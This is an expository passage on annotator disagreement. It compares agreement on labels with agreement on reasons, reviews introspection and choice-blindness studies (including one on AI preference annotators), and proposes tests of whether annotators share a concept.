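| Judge 3 | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

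Two of the three judges vote to cancel the contract, but a majority rejects each reason for doing so. Only judge 1 would support an opinion based on deception, and only judge 2 would support one based on threats. The court could truthfully report that a majority found deception or threats, but not that a majority found either one in particular.

The vote can even be unanimous. In List and Pettit's example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a workplace safety measure. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. The first employee thinks the measure would be ineffective, the second thinks the danger is not serious, and the third thinks the loss would be too great. Each accepts the other two conditions. All three therefore vote against the measure, although for each condition, a majority thinks it is met.

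The three employees agree on the label, but each reason given for it is rejected by two of them. Reading each other's explanations reassured many of the ToxiREX annotators, but it might start an argument among these employees.

Annotation guidelines can create the same situation. Suppose the instructions define a comment as toxic if it contains an insult or a threat. One annotator sees only an insult, another sees only a threat, and a third sees neither. A majority vote on the label would give "toxic", but separate majority votes on insult and threat would find neither. A dataset that collects structured rationales could then contain a final label that contradicts its final reasons.

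### Two experts on human rights cases

These examples show that lawyers can agree on an outcome for different reasons, but not how often they do. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Two experts in human rights law, both of whom had worked or trained at the court, read the facts of 40 cases. Many applicants alleged violations of more than one article, so there were 76 pairs of a case and an alleged article.

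For each pair, the experts saw which article the applicant had invoked, predicted whether there was a violation, and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. In earlier legal datasets, experts already knew the outcome and had to justify it, much as the e-SNLI explainers justified a fixed label. The new dataset can therefore provide evidence about both label and rationale agreement.

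The published averages suggest that the experts predicted different outcomes for roughly one pair in six. Their highlights had a mean kappa of 0.34 when the predictions differed and 0.23 when they matched. The overall mean was 0.24, so the predictions must have matched for most pairs. One sentence in the paper defines the two groups the other way round, which would mean that the experts nearly always contradicted each other. That is hard to believe of two specialists and conflicts with the paper's discussion of the result.

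Agreement on the highlights was weak. Xu and colleagues calculated kappa word by word, and the scores for individual pairs ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 were above 0.4. The case texts averaged 2,764 words, of which one expert highlighted 485 on average and the other 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that the experts had about 150 highlighted words in common, compared with about 65 expected by chance. The difference in length explains little of this. If all the shorter highlights had fallen inside the longer ones, kappa would have been about 0.85. (These conversions are approximate, because the researchers counted very common words such as "the" as unmarked.)

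When the experts predicted the same outcome, they still marked mostly different words. This does not prove that their reasons differed as much, because overlap measures have the limits already described for highlighted text. The guidelines also instructed the experts to mark a repeated fact only once in most cases, generally at its first mention. If two experts marked different mentions, these would not count as overlap, even though both experts relied on the same fact.

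### Which sources of disagreement predicted low agreement?

Xu and colleagues divided the possible sources of disagreement into those in the data and those in the annotator. They then tested whether measurable features of the cases were associated with higher or lower kappa.

| Source of disagreement | Form it takes in these cases | Feature tested | Agreement on highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: genuine ambiguity | The law permits several interpretations | The court's judges split on the outcome | Higher |
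| | | The court lists the case as a key case | No clear difference |
| Data: how the text was produced | The account of the facts is unclear or repetitive | Number of paragraphs | Lower in longer accounts |
| Data: missing context | The allegation is not specific enough | The court's database omits the allegation | Lower |
| | | The allegation concerns Article 6 | Lower |
| Annotator: subjectivity | Opinions, training and experience differ | The experts predicted different outcomes | Higher |
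| | | Only one expert knew the case | No clear difference |
| Annotator: noise | Careless marking or problems with the software | None | Not tested |
| Annotator: change over time | An expert's views or the case law change | None | Not tested |

The clearest predictor of low agreement was missing information about the allegation. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, has many parts, but the experts were told only that the applicant had invoked it, so one might look for evidence of delay while the other looked for evidence of a biased court. The court's database also tends to leave out an applicant's secondary allegations. Xu and colleagues restored these for the experts but did not mark them as secondary. Agreement was low in both groups, the Article 6 allegations and the restored ones. Mean kappa was 0.09 for one group and 0.15 for the other, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the remaining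 pairs.

The experts may therefore have agreed weakly partly because they were answering different questions. A more specific allegation could have made their highlights more similar without changing either expert's view of the law. Similarly, a clearer definition of the labels might have removed the disagreement between annotators A and D on the hunches item.

Two results were the opposite of what the researchers expected. Highlights matched better when the experts predicted different outcomes, and also when the court's judges had split. The experts suggested that they sometimes picked out the same facts but interpreted them differently. For the split cases, Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have become settled by the time the experts read them. A split may also be a sign that the case depends on a few prominent facts, which any lawyer would mark.

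These comparisons are fragile. The 76 pairs come from only 40 cases and two people, and the experts seem to have disagreed on the outcome in only about a dozen pairs. The researchers ran seven tests, and only the results for split votes and for one of the two allegation features would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. There is stronger evidence that the experts' highlights overlapped little when their predictions matched than that they overlapped more when their predictions differed.

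### Judges' votes do not record their reasons

The court's judges agree on outcomes much more often than the experts agreed on highlights. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) collected the judges' votes on 17,604 pairs, each made up of a case and an article that was allegedly violated. The judges split on only about 7% of the pairs. When a panel of seven split, usually only one judge dissented. Even if every split had been as close as possible, two judges picked at random from the same panel would have voted the same way about 95% of the time.

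This figure is not comparable with label agreement between annotators, who work independently, because judges discuss a case before they vote and many cases fall under well-established law. The figure also doesn't measure rationale agreement. The dataset would count a judge who joins a unanimous vote as agreeing, even if that judge writes a concurring opinion that rejects part of the reasoning.

The researchers looked for the causes of split votes by comparing features of the cases. Judges were more divided when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group, and slightly more divided when the accused state ranked highly for democracy. The researchers conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the social and political context of a case. This plausibly explains when judges disagree, but it doesn't show any individual judge's reasons. Finding those would require reading and categorizing the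 written opinions, including the concurring ones.

### When one expert evaluates another's reasons

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had one legal expert evaluate passages selected by another expert and by software. Expert A, who already knew that the court had found a violation and of which article, read the facts of ten cases from the same court and highlighted those that supported the outcome. Two automatic methods also extracted passages from each case to explain a language model's prediction. Expert B then read only the selected passages and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to reach one.

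The machine-extracted passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases for one method and in seven for the other. Many were fragments, such as part of a date or a clause without a verb. Expert A had usually selected whole paragraphs or long continuous passages, and Expert B found these far more sufficient.

This suggests that one lawyer can recognize another's reasons as adequate. It does not show whether they would choose the same reasons, because Expert B never selected any facts to compare with Expert A's. The study also does not measure label agreement, because Expert A received the outcome in advance. Readability may explain much of the contrast with the machines, since Expert B could hardly accept a reason that made no sense as a sentence.

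While preparing the study, Namazov and colleagues also had several experts judge machine-extracted passages from five cases. The experts agreed fairly well on whether each passage supported the outcome, with an alpha of 0.73 for one method and 0.53 for the other. Both values far exceed the mean kappa of 0.24 for the two experts who highlighted facts themselves, but accepting or rejecting a short passage is easier than choosing the important facts from thousands of words. The experts had also discussed earlier cases to settle their criteria, and they rejected more than nine in ten of the passages. Their agreement mainly shows that they could recognize bad reasons, and they might still have chosen different good ones.

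## Do stated rationales reveal why a label was chosen?

A stated rationale shows how an annotator defends a label, but it is weaker evidence of why the annotator chose it. In experiments, people have fluently explained choices they never made. These experiments do not show that ordinary explanations are invented, and in at least one kind of task people can report quite accurately what guided them.

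Measures of rationale agreement assume that annotators' stated reasons are why they chose their labels. If annotators instead choose a label first and then look for a reason, they may give different reasons even when they decided in the same way, or give the same reason only because they share an idea of what a good reason sounds like.

### The stockings experiment

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case against trusting people's explanations of their own choices. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position had influenced their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

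Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and instead name whatever seems a plausible cause. On this view, an explanation can be right only when the real cause is also an obvious one. Their evidence includes the finding that people who only read about an experiment predicted much the same influences that its participants reported. Similarly, an annotator who prefers a chatbot response partly because it came second might say they chose it for its clarity.

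In another of their studies, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word (here, "Tide") rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason, instead giving explanations such as "My mother uses Tide".

These explanations may be less wrong than they look. If 10% would have given the expected word anyway, the cue changed the answer of only about half of those who gave it, and even for them the mother's detergent may have helped. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their results to estimate how often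 people are wrong in general.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article on the stockings experiment, argues that the experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. A shopper might have compared the fabrics and honestly judged the last pair to be finer. The shopper's report of that comparison would be accurate, even if the pair seemed finer because of its position. This is a fair defence of the shopper, but it is less useful to someone building a dataset, because moving the pair would then change the choice, and the shopper's stated reason would not predict that.

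### Choice blindness

The stockings experiment shows a mismatch across a group, but not which individuals gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that can identify them in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it.

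Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened, and no more than 26% when swaps they identified in later interviews are included. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been the reason for the choice. Others fitted only the face originally chosen, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), by the same group, compared new sets of explanations, 163 of swapped choices and 228 of real ones, using word counts and a statistical measure of meaning, and again found very few differences.

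The 2005 paper raises the possibility that people usually invent their explanations, and that any claim that a report is truthful needs to be argued for. Similar wording in true and invented explanations does not establish this. People explaining why they like a face will mention eyes, hair and a smile whether or not these mattered, so the two kinds of explanation could easily look alike. But the similarity means that a dataset builder can't remove invented rationales by keeping only the detailed or confident ones.

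### Annotators who justified the response they had rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the same method to preference annotation. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. For ten pairs, they also had to justify their choice on a new page, which normally showed only the response they had chosen. For four of the ten, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it as the better one.

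This produced 200 swaps. Annotators reported 18 of them (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators reported none. Wu then sorted all 200 justifications by what they referred to.

| The justification refers to | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% | The annotator objects that this is not the response they selected |
| The response the annotator chose | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for detail about Columbus's aims, which only the chosen response gave |
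| The rejected response on the page | 42 | 21% | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the rejected response had |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the annotator chose a response that explained Lucifer's association with the planet Venus. The next page displayed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet. The annotator praised this second response as specific and accurate for describing the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, which cannot have been the reason for choosing the first.

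Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the rejected response, so the 91% figure is easy to misread. In 111 of the unreported swaps, the justification could refer to only one of the responses, and in 69 of these (62%) it referred to the one the annotator had chosen. Those annotators apparently remembered something about their choice, which partly answers the objection that people make up their reasons afterwards. But they may have remembered the response without remembering why they preferred it. An annotator could recall that the response covered Columbus's aims and offer this as a reason on the spot.

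The sorting is also somewhat uncertain, because language models did most of it, with manual checks, and because two responses to the same prompt often share content. Wu sorted only the justifications from swapped pairs. Sorting justifications from ordinary pairs in the same way would show how often people normally refer to anything specific.

The experiment shows that annotators will justify choices they did not make, but it cannot show that they invent their justifications on ordinary pairs, where the page displays the response they chose and what they write about it may be true. Many of the preferences may also have been weak. Annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, slightly above chance, and people with firmer reasons might notice a swap more often.

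The experiment also does not show that the recorded preferences were wrong, because each swap came after the annotator had chosen. Wu further argues that unstable preferences weaken the reward models trained on them, but this claim needs separate evidence.

### Did people fail to notice, or fail to object?

Some people notice a swap but don't report it at the time. In Wu's study, nine annotators who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication with 32 people in Singapore, found that participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately, with 12 people reporting at least one. Another 12 mentioned the swaps when later asked about problems with the task, which brought the total to 75% of participants.

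In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the manipulation, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet, with few false alarms. They recognized about five in six of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened more on unreported swaps than on ordinary choices, a sign of surprise.

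Ten participants never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them.

Participants in this experiment had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining, so its detection rates may not apply to Wu's annotators. Grassi and colleagues also used a different rule for counting reports, under which a clear reference to the original choice counted even if the participant did not object. Under that rule, as many as 87 of the 200 swaps in Wu's study (44%) could have counted as reported, instead of 9%.

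If people often notice swaps without objecting, choice blindness is much weaker evidence that they don't know what they chose. But their rationales are no more trustworthy, because an annotator who notices the swap and praises the response anyway has still given a false reason, perhaps only because the form required one.

### Explaining one's own label or someone else's

Wu swapped annotators' labels without telling them, so they unknowingly explained labels that were not their own. The e-SNLI explainers knew they were explaining labels they had not chosen, so their explanations show how a label can be defended rather than why anyone chose it.

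Explanations collected together with labels, as in LiveNLI, can at least be true reports of why an annotator chose a label. Nisbett and Wilson's objection still applies, though, because their participants were also explaining their own choices, sometimes only seconds after making them.

The instructions can add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues asked LiveNLI annotators to provide new information, refer to specific parts of the sentences and avoid simply repeating them. These requests are sensible ways to get informative explanations, but an annotator who chose a label because the answer seemed obvious would have had to write something more than that.

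Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that "explanation" covers several things. Some explanations give evidence for the label, such as highlighted words. Others give a procedure for labelling, which psychologists would not call an explanation, and others describe the mechanism that leads from the item to the label. Annotators asked why an item has a certain label must first turn this into a more specific question, and two annotators may choose different ones.

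An annotator can also truthfully explain why a label is correct without describing how they chose it. Someone who recognized a contradiction at a glance might justify their answer with a careful, sound argument that they fully believe but did not use when choosing the label.

For some tasks, Tan doubts that people can give valid explanations, because explaining a label can take a deeper understanding than choosing it. For example, a reader may reliably recognize sarcasm without being able to explain how. If two such readers give different explanations, both may be describing the same skill inaccurately.

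### True but incomplete reasons

An accurate rationale can still leave out an important reason. In the LiveNLI item about George Stephanopoulos, one annotator gave two reasons for choosing neutral, either of which would have been enough, and another gave only the second. If the first annotator had given only the first reason, the two would have seemed to have different reasons, even though both held the second. Many of the differences between the ToxiREX annotators were also between compatible reasons.

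Omissions like this can greatly reduce measured agreement. Suppose two annotators hold the same two reasons for a label and each writes down only one. If each mentions the more obvious reason with probability p, then

chance that their stated reasons match = p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators have the same two reasons for a label but each states only one, they will state the same reason 50% of the time if they pick at random, and still only about 63% of the time if each picks the more obvious reason three times out of four. In LiveNLI, pairs of annotators shared a reason category 62% of the time on items where all four chose the same label. Annotators could produce that figure whether their reasons were identical or different. Asking them for every reason they consider sufficient, not just the main one, would help distinguish the two cases.

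### Checking reasons against choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can report what guided their choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that varied in nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices.

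The two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. Observers saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for estimating that person's weights accurately. Their correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson had found that outsiders gave much the same explanations as participants, but here the participants knew something about their own choices that outsiders could not work out.

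This result may not apply to ordinary rationales. The study listed the attributes, told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked them about 100 choices together. An annotator who explains a single label has to identify the relevant features unaided. Accuracy also varied widely between participants, and only 35% to 47% of them correctly reported which mental shortcuts they had used.

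Still, the method would suit preference annotation well. After a batch of comparisons, developers could ask annotators how much accuracy, length and tone had mattered, and check the answers against their choices.

A researcher can test the rationale for a single label by removing the feature the annotator cited and asking for the label again. Suppose an annotator says they prefer a response because it lists the steps, but still prefers it when the same steps appear as a paragraph. This shows that the list was not necessary to the preference, but it does not prove the rationale false, because the annotator may also have had another sufficient reason.

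A simpler check is to give the annotator the same item again later. A repeated reason might only be a habit, since the student whose mother uses Tide would probably give that reason again. But if the annotator repeats the label and gives a different reason, at least one of the two reasons was incomplete or did not describe the decision.

### How consistent are annotators with themselves?

Repeating an item is only informative if we know how consistent people normally are, and researchers rarely measure this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. They then had 16 crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart, with 50 items for each of four tasks.

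| Task | Same annotator, two weeks apart | Different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Natural language inference | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Annotators contradicted themselves on about 26% of items and one another on about 33%. Much of the apparent disagreement between people could therefore come from each person's own inconsistency. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary text, since the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Two earlier studies they reviewed found that annotators were less consistent when more time passed between the two rounds of labeling.

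Abercrombie and colleagues tested whether self-consistency could help to explain disagreement without asking annotators for reasons. Annotators with firm but different views should repeat their own labels, while those who find an item unclear should sometimes change theirs. Two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not predict which items had consistent labels, and the experts barely agreed with each other on some tasks.

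The crowdworkers repeated their labels but not their reasons. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) comes closer to testing how stable an interpretation is. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment a role in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73), but the roles were much less so (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the expert often started the same role slightly earlier or later in the text, so the expert's overall reading of the story changed less than the low kappas suggest.

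This result comes from one person, who had also designed the scheme, so it may not be typical. But it shows that someone can divide a text in nearly the same places twice and interpret the parts differently each time. Similarly, annotators who reliably highlight the same words may still interpret those words inconsistently.

Agreement between different annotators' reasons needs to be compared with how often each annotator gives the same reason twice. LiveNLI's 62% agreement between annotators would be strong evidence that they reasoned differently if each of them, explaining the same labels a second time, had repeated the same kind of reason 95% of the time. It would be almost no evidence if they had done so only 65% of the time.

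### What different reasons for the same label can mean

How to interpret a difference between two rationales depends on how the annotators produced them.

| If the rationales are | Different reasons for the same label may mean that |
|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | The annotators decided on different grounds and may disagree about new items |
| Accurate but incomplete | The annotators share some or all of their grounds but mentioned different ones |
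| Constructed after the decision | The annotators defend labels differently, and what led them to decide may or may not differ |
| Unstable over time | Either annotator might have given the other's reason on another day |

All four are probably true of some rationales, and a single round of annotation can't show which is true of a given one. Matching rationales are open to the same doubts. Two annotators who come up with their reasons after choosing a label may both write that a response is "clear and accurate" because that is what people normally say about a good response.

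Even a constructed reason may influence later decisions. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice continued to prefer it in later choices, and others in which swapping people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. Asking annotators to justify each label could therefore change how they label the next items.

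## How can one test whether annotators share a concept?

The most informative test is to give annotators new items on which their stated reasons predict different labels. Agreement on ordinary items is much weaker evidence, because people who follow different rules can label nearly all of them the same way. Annotators also contradict themselves, so a test has to compare how often two annotators agree with how often each gives the same label when shown an item again.

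### What "sharing a concept" can mean

Two annotators might share a concept in any of three senses:

- They gave the same labels to the items they have seen.
- They would give the same labels to every possible item.
- They use the same criteria to choose labels.

Label agreement measures only whether annotators gave the same labels to the items they have seen. Even annotators who would agree on every possible item may use different criteria. If one person calls a triangle regular because its sides are equal and another because its angles are equal, they will agree on every triangle, since a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles.

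Annotators who share a concept can still assign different labels because they disagree about the facts. For example, two annotators may both call advice harmful if it is likely to injure the person who follows it, but disagree about whether a herbal supplement is dangerous.

People can also use different criteria for years without anyone noticing. A US government survey asks whether people have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, describe earlier research which found that 23% of respondents had counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54% counted a cigarette after a single puff. Heavy smokers would answer yes under either rule and people who have never smoked would answer no, so the difference affects only people who have smoked lightly or occasionally.

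### Why matching labels never settle the question

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known version of the problem in 1982. In his example, a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and the person's past answers don't show which rule they were following. A longer list of answers would rule out this version of quus, but not one that departs from addition at some higher number.

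In principle, asking a person for their rule doesn't help. They might explain that they count two groups together, but their past use of "count" also fits more than one rule.

Several simple rules often fit the same annotation labels, so annotators' labels may not show which rule they use, even if we make the reasonable assumption that people follow fairly simple rules rather than ones like quus. Suppose annotators F and G label advice as harmful or not harmful. F asks whether the advice is likely to hurt the person who follows it, and G asks whether it is likely to hurt anyone.

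| Advice | F's label | G's label |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the sun through ordinary sunglasses | Harmful | Harmful |
| Throw water on burning oil | Harmful | Harmful |
| Replace your insulin with cinnamon | Harmful | Harmful |
| Ignore a snake bite unless it swells | Harmful | Harmful |
| Drink more water on hot days | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Wear a helmet when cycling | Not harmful | Not harmful |
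| See a doctor about chest pain | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Save a little money each month | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Sell your car without mentioning that the brakes are failing | Not harmful | Harmful |

After eight items, F and G have a kappa of 1. Their rationales might match too, since both could write that throwing water on burning oil causes serious burns. The difference between F and G appears only on the item about the car, which endangers the buyer but not the seller who follows the advice.

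### How many agreements are enough?

Although no number of agreements proves that two people follow the same rule, it is possible to calculate how likely a sample is to miss a difference. If two rules give different labels to a share e of the items in some population, then

chance that n random items all miss the difference = (1 − e)ⁿ

A small set of well-chosen items can reveal a difference between two annotators' rules more reliably than a large random sample. If the rules differ on 2% of items, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of those items is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If researchers instead draw 20 items from a pool in which the rules differ on 20%, the chance falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

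The same formula gives an upper limit on e, the share of items on which two annotators differ, when they have agreed on all n items tested. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ to 5% and solving for e gives roughly 3/n. After 100 agreements, one can be 95% confident that the annotators differ on no more than about 3% of items, and after 20, on no more than about 15%.

This limit holds only for the population that the items came from. Suppose 1% of the comments on a website are edge cases, and two annotators disagree about all of them but agree about the rest. A random sample of 100 comments has a 37% chance of containing no edge cases. The annotators would agree on every sampled comment, and the conclusion that they differ on at most 3% of the website's comments would be correct, even though they disagree about every edge case.

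The calculation also assumes that annotators never slip. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, crowdworkers who labelled the same items twice changed about a quarter of their labels, so one disagreement does not prove that two people follow different rules. Repeating items provides a better benchmark. If an annotator calls an item harmful with probability p each time they see it, then

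chance that two of their own answers match = p² + (1 − p)²

If, for each item, two annotators have the same probability p of applying a label, they will agree with each other as often as each agrees with themselves when labeling the items again. Fallible annotators who share a concept should show this pattern. If they agree with each other less often than with themselves, they differ in some stable way, although the difference could be in their beliefs about the facts rather than their criteria.

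### Untypical cases reveal more

Random samples tend to miss differences between annotators' concepts because people disagree mostly about unusual cases. In 1973, the linguist William Labov studied how people name cups and bowls of different heights and widths. People agreed more about typical examples than about unusual ones, and they drew the boundary between cups and bowls in different places.

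McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found the same pattern across many everyday categories. They asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, and asked them again about a month later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers in the second session. On less typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Vagueness* gives another of their examples, whether an elevator is a vehicle.

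Some of this disagreement therefore comes from individuals who are unsure and might answer either way. But the students were much more consistent with themselves than with one another, so they must also have differed in more lasting ways. Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, describe an analysis by Steven Verheyen and Gert Storms that found such differences in five of eight categories. One group of people counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time, but hiking only 40% of the time. Another group did the reverse. The two groups may have disagreed over whether skill or physical effort matters more, but the researchers had not collected reasons, so this was a guess made afterwards. The difference between the groups would not have shown up if the test had used only clear examples of sports, such as football and tennis.

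Researchers can probably identify borderline items better by finding items whose labels change on repetition, or by designing items on which plausible criteria conflict, than by asking annotators which items are borderline. Hampton (2024) reports in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* that people are no more consistent in deciding whether something is a clear case than in deciding whether it belongs to the category at all.

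People can also differ over typical cases. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 253 people adjusted the features of cartoon faces to make them look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people rated the resulting faces for six emotions. The raters' disagreement about whether a face looked positive or negative overall was greatest for the ambiguous faces. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones.

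This does not contradict the earlier results, because the participants used sliders, and two people who move the slider to different points on the happy side would still both label the face "happy". Also, no one rated the same face twice, so Liu and colleagues could not check how much of the variation would appear between two ratings by the same person.

### Four tests and what their results would mean

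Researchers can test for a shared concept in at least four ways. Each requires repeated items to measure how often annotators change their own answers.

| Test | Result that supports a shared concept | Result that counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| New items on which the stated reasons predict different labels | Both annotators choose the same labels | Each chooses the labels that their own reason predicts |
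| Small edits that remove a cited reason | The edit has the same effect on both annotators' labels | The edit changes one annotator's labels but not the other's |
| Predicting new labels from rationales | Each annotator's reasons predict the other's labels as well as their own | Each annotator's reasons predict their own labels better |
| Judging which items are similar | Annotators match each other as often as they match themselves | They match themselves more often |

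### Items on which the reasons conflict

The variant of the hunches item whose hypothesis describes the hunches as realistic is one such test. Annotator B reasoned that authors usually know their subject, so B should choose entailment. Annotator D reasoned that the premise does not state the hypothesis. That would normally support neutral, but D used it to justify contradiction, so by the same rule D should choose contradiction again. If both chose entailment, D's stated reason could not have been D's whole rule, and B and D might share a concept.

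Duan and Lupyan used this design to study what people mean by ordinary words. They asked, for example, whether a train is more similar to a motorcycle or to a platform. Someone who groups things by kind should choose the motorcycle, because both are vehicles, while someone who groups them by situation should choose the platform, because trains are found there. Questions about animals similarly set biological class against habitat and other associations.

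In the first experiment, 36 of the 54 people answered the animal questions consistently enough for a model based on these two kinds of similarity to predict their choices better than chance. Most relied heavily on biological class, but some relied on it much less. In a second experiment with 80 people, those who grouped animals by kind also tended to group objects by kind (correlation 0.33). People who understand one word differently may therefore differ on others too, though a correlation of this size leaves many exceptions.

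Duan and Lupyan then tested whether such differences matter when people communicate. One group of participants wrote three clues for each of 20 words, such as "bird", "beak" and "scavenger" for "vulture", and another group guessed the words. Guessers did slightly better when they and the clue-writer relied on kinds to a similar degree. The effect was barely significant and appeared mainly in pairs who both relied on kinds heavily. Most pairs could evidently communicate without relying on kinds to the same degree, at least for common animals and objects.

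### Removing a cited reason

One can test whether two annotators share a concept by taking an existing item, removing the feature that one annotator cited as a reason, and having both label the edited version. This can show whether the feature mattered equally to both. A small edit gives a cleaner comparison than items designed from scratch, which can differ in ways unrelated to the annotators' reasons.

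Suppose someone with flatmates at home during a power cut is advised to run a petrol generator in the kitchen, where the fumes could kill. Three edits to this example distinguish between three possible rules for what counts as harmful advice.

| Version | Hurts the person who follows it | Hurts other people | Hurts anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: everyone is at home | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
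| The person lives alone | Harmful | Not harmful | Harmful |
| The person starts the generator and goes out | Not harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| The generator is outdoors, far from any window | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |

Annotators who follow different rules all label the original harmful, and may all give the same reason, that the fumes are deadly. But each rule produces a different pattern of labels across the four versions. For example, annotator F considers only the person who follows the advice and would change the label when that person goes out, while annotator G considers everyone and would keep it.

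An annotator may keep a label after an edit removes one reason for it because they have another sufficient reason. The edit can also have side effects. For example, leaving a generator unattended adds a risk of fire, and an annotator might keep the label "harmful" because of that risk alone. Using several different edits that remove the same reason would reduce this problem, as would control edits that change an unimportant detail, such as moving the generator from the kitchen to the hall.

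If annotators change about a quarter of their labels when they see the same item again, one changed label after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused the change. Researchers need to edit many items and check whether labels change more often than they do when items are repeated unedited.

### Predicting one annotator's labels from another's reasons

If two annotators share criteria, swapping their rationales should not make predictions of their labels less accurate. Djalal, Hampton and colleagues (2018) ran a version of this test in *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization*. They had 16 adults list the properties of eight categories, such as fruit and vehicles, as if explaining each word to someone who did not know it. The participants then picked out the members of each category from 15 pictures.

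Other people judged which properties each pictured thing had. The researchers used these judgments to score each picture on the properties that a particular person had listed, then used the scores to predict that person's choices. They then paired each list with someone else's choices and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. In almost 99% of these repetitions, the lists carried less weight in predicting other people's choices than they had in predicting the choices of the people who wrote them.

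The participants' criteria were therefore not entirely interchangeable. The study does not show that their criteria were very different, though, because a swap can make predictions reliably but only slightly worse. People also mostly agreed about which pictures belonged in each category.

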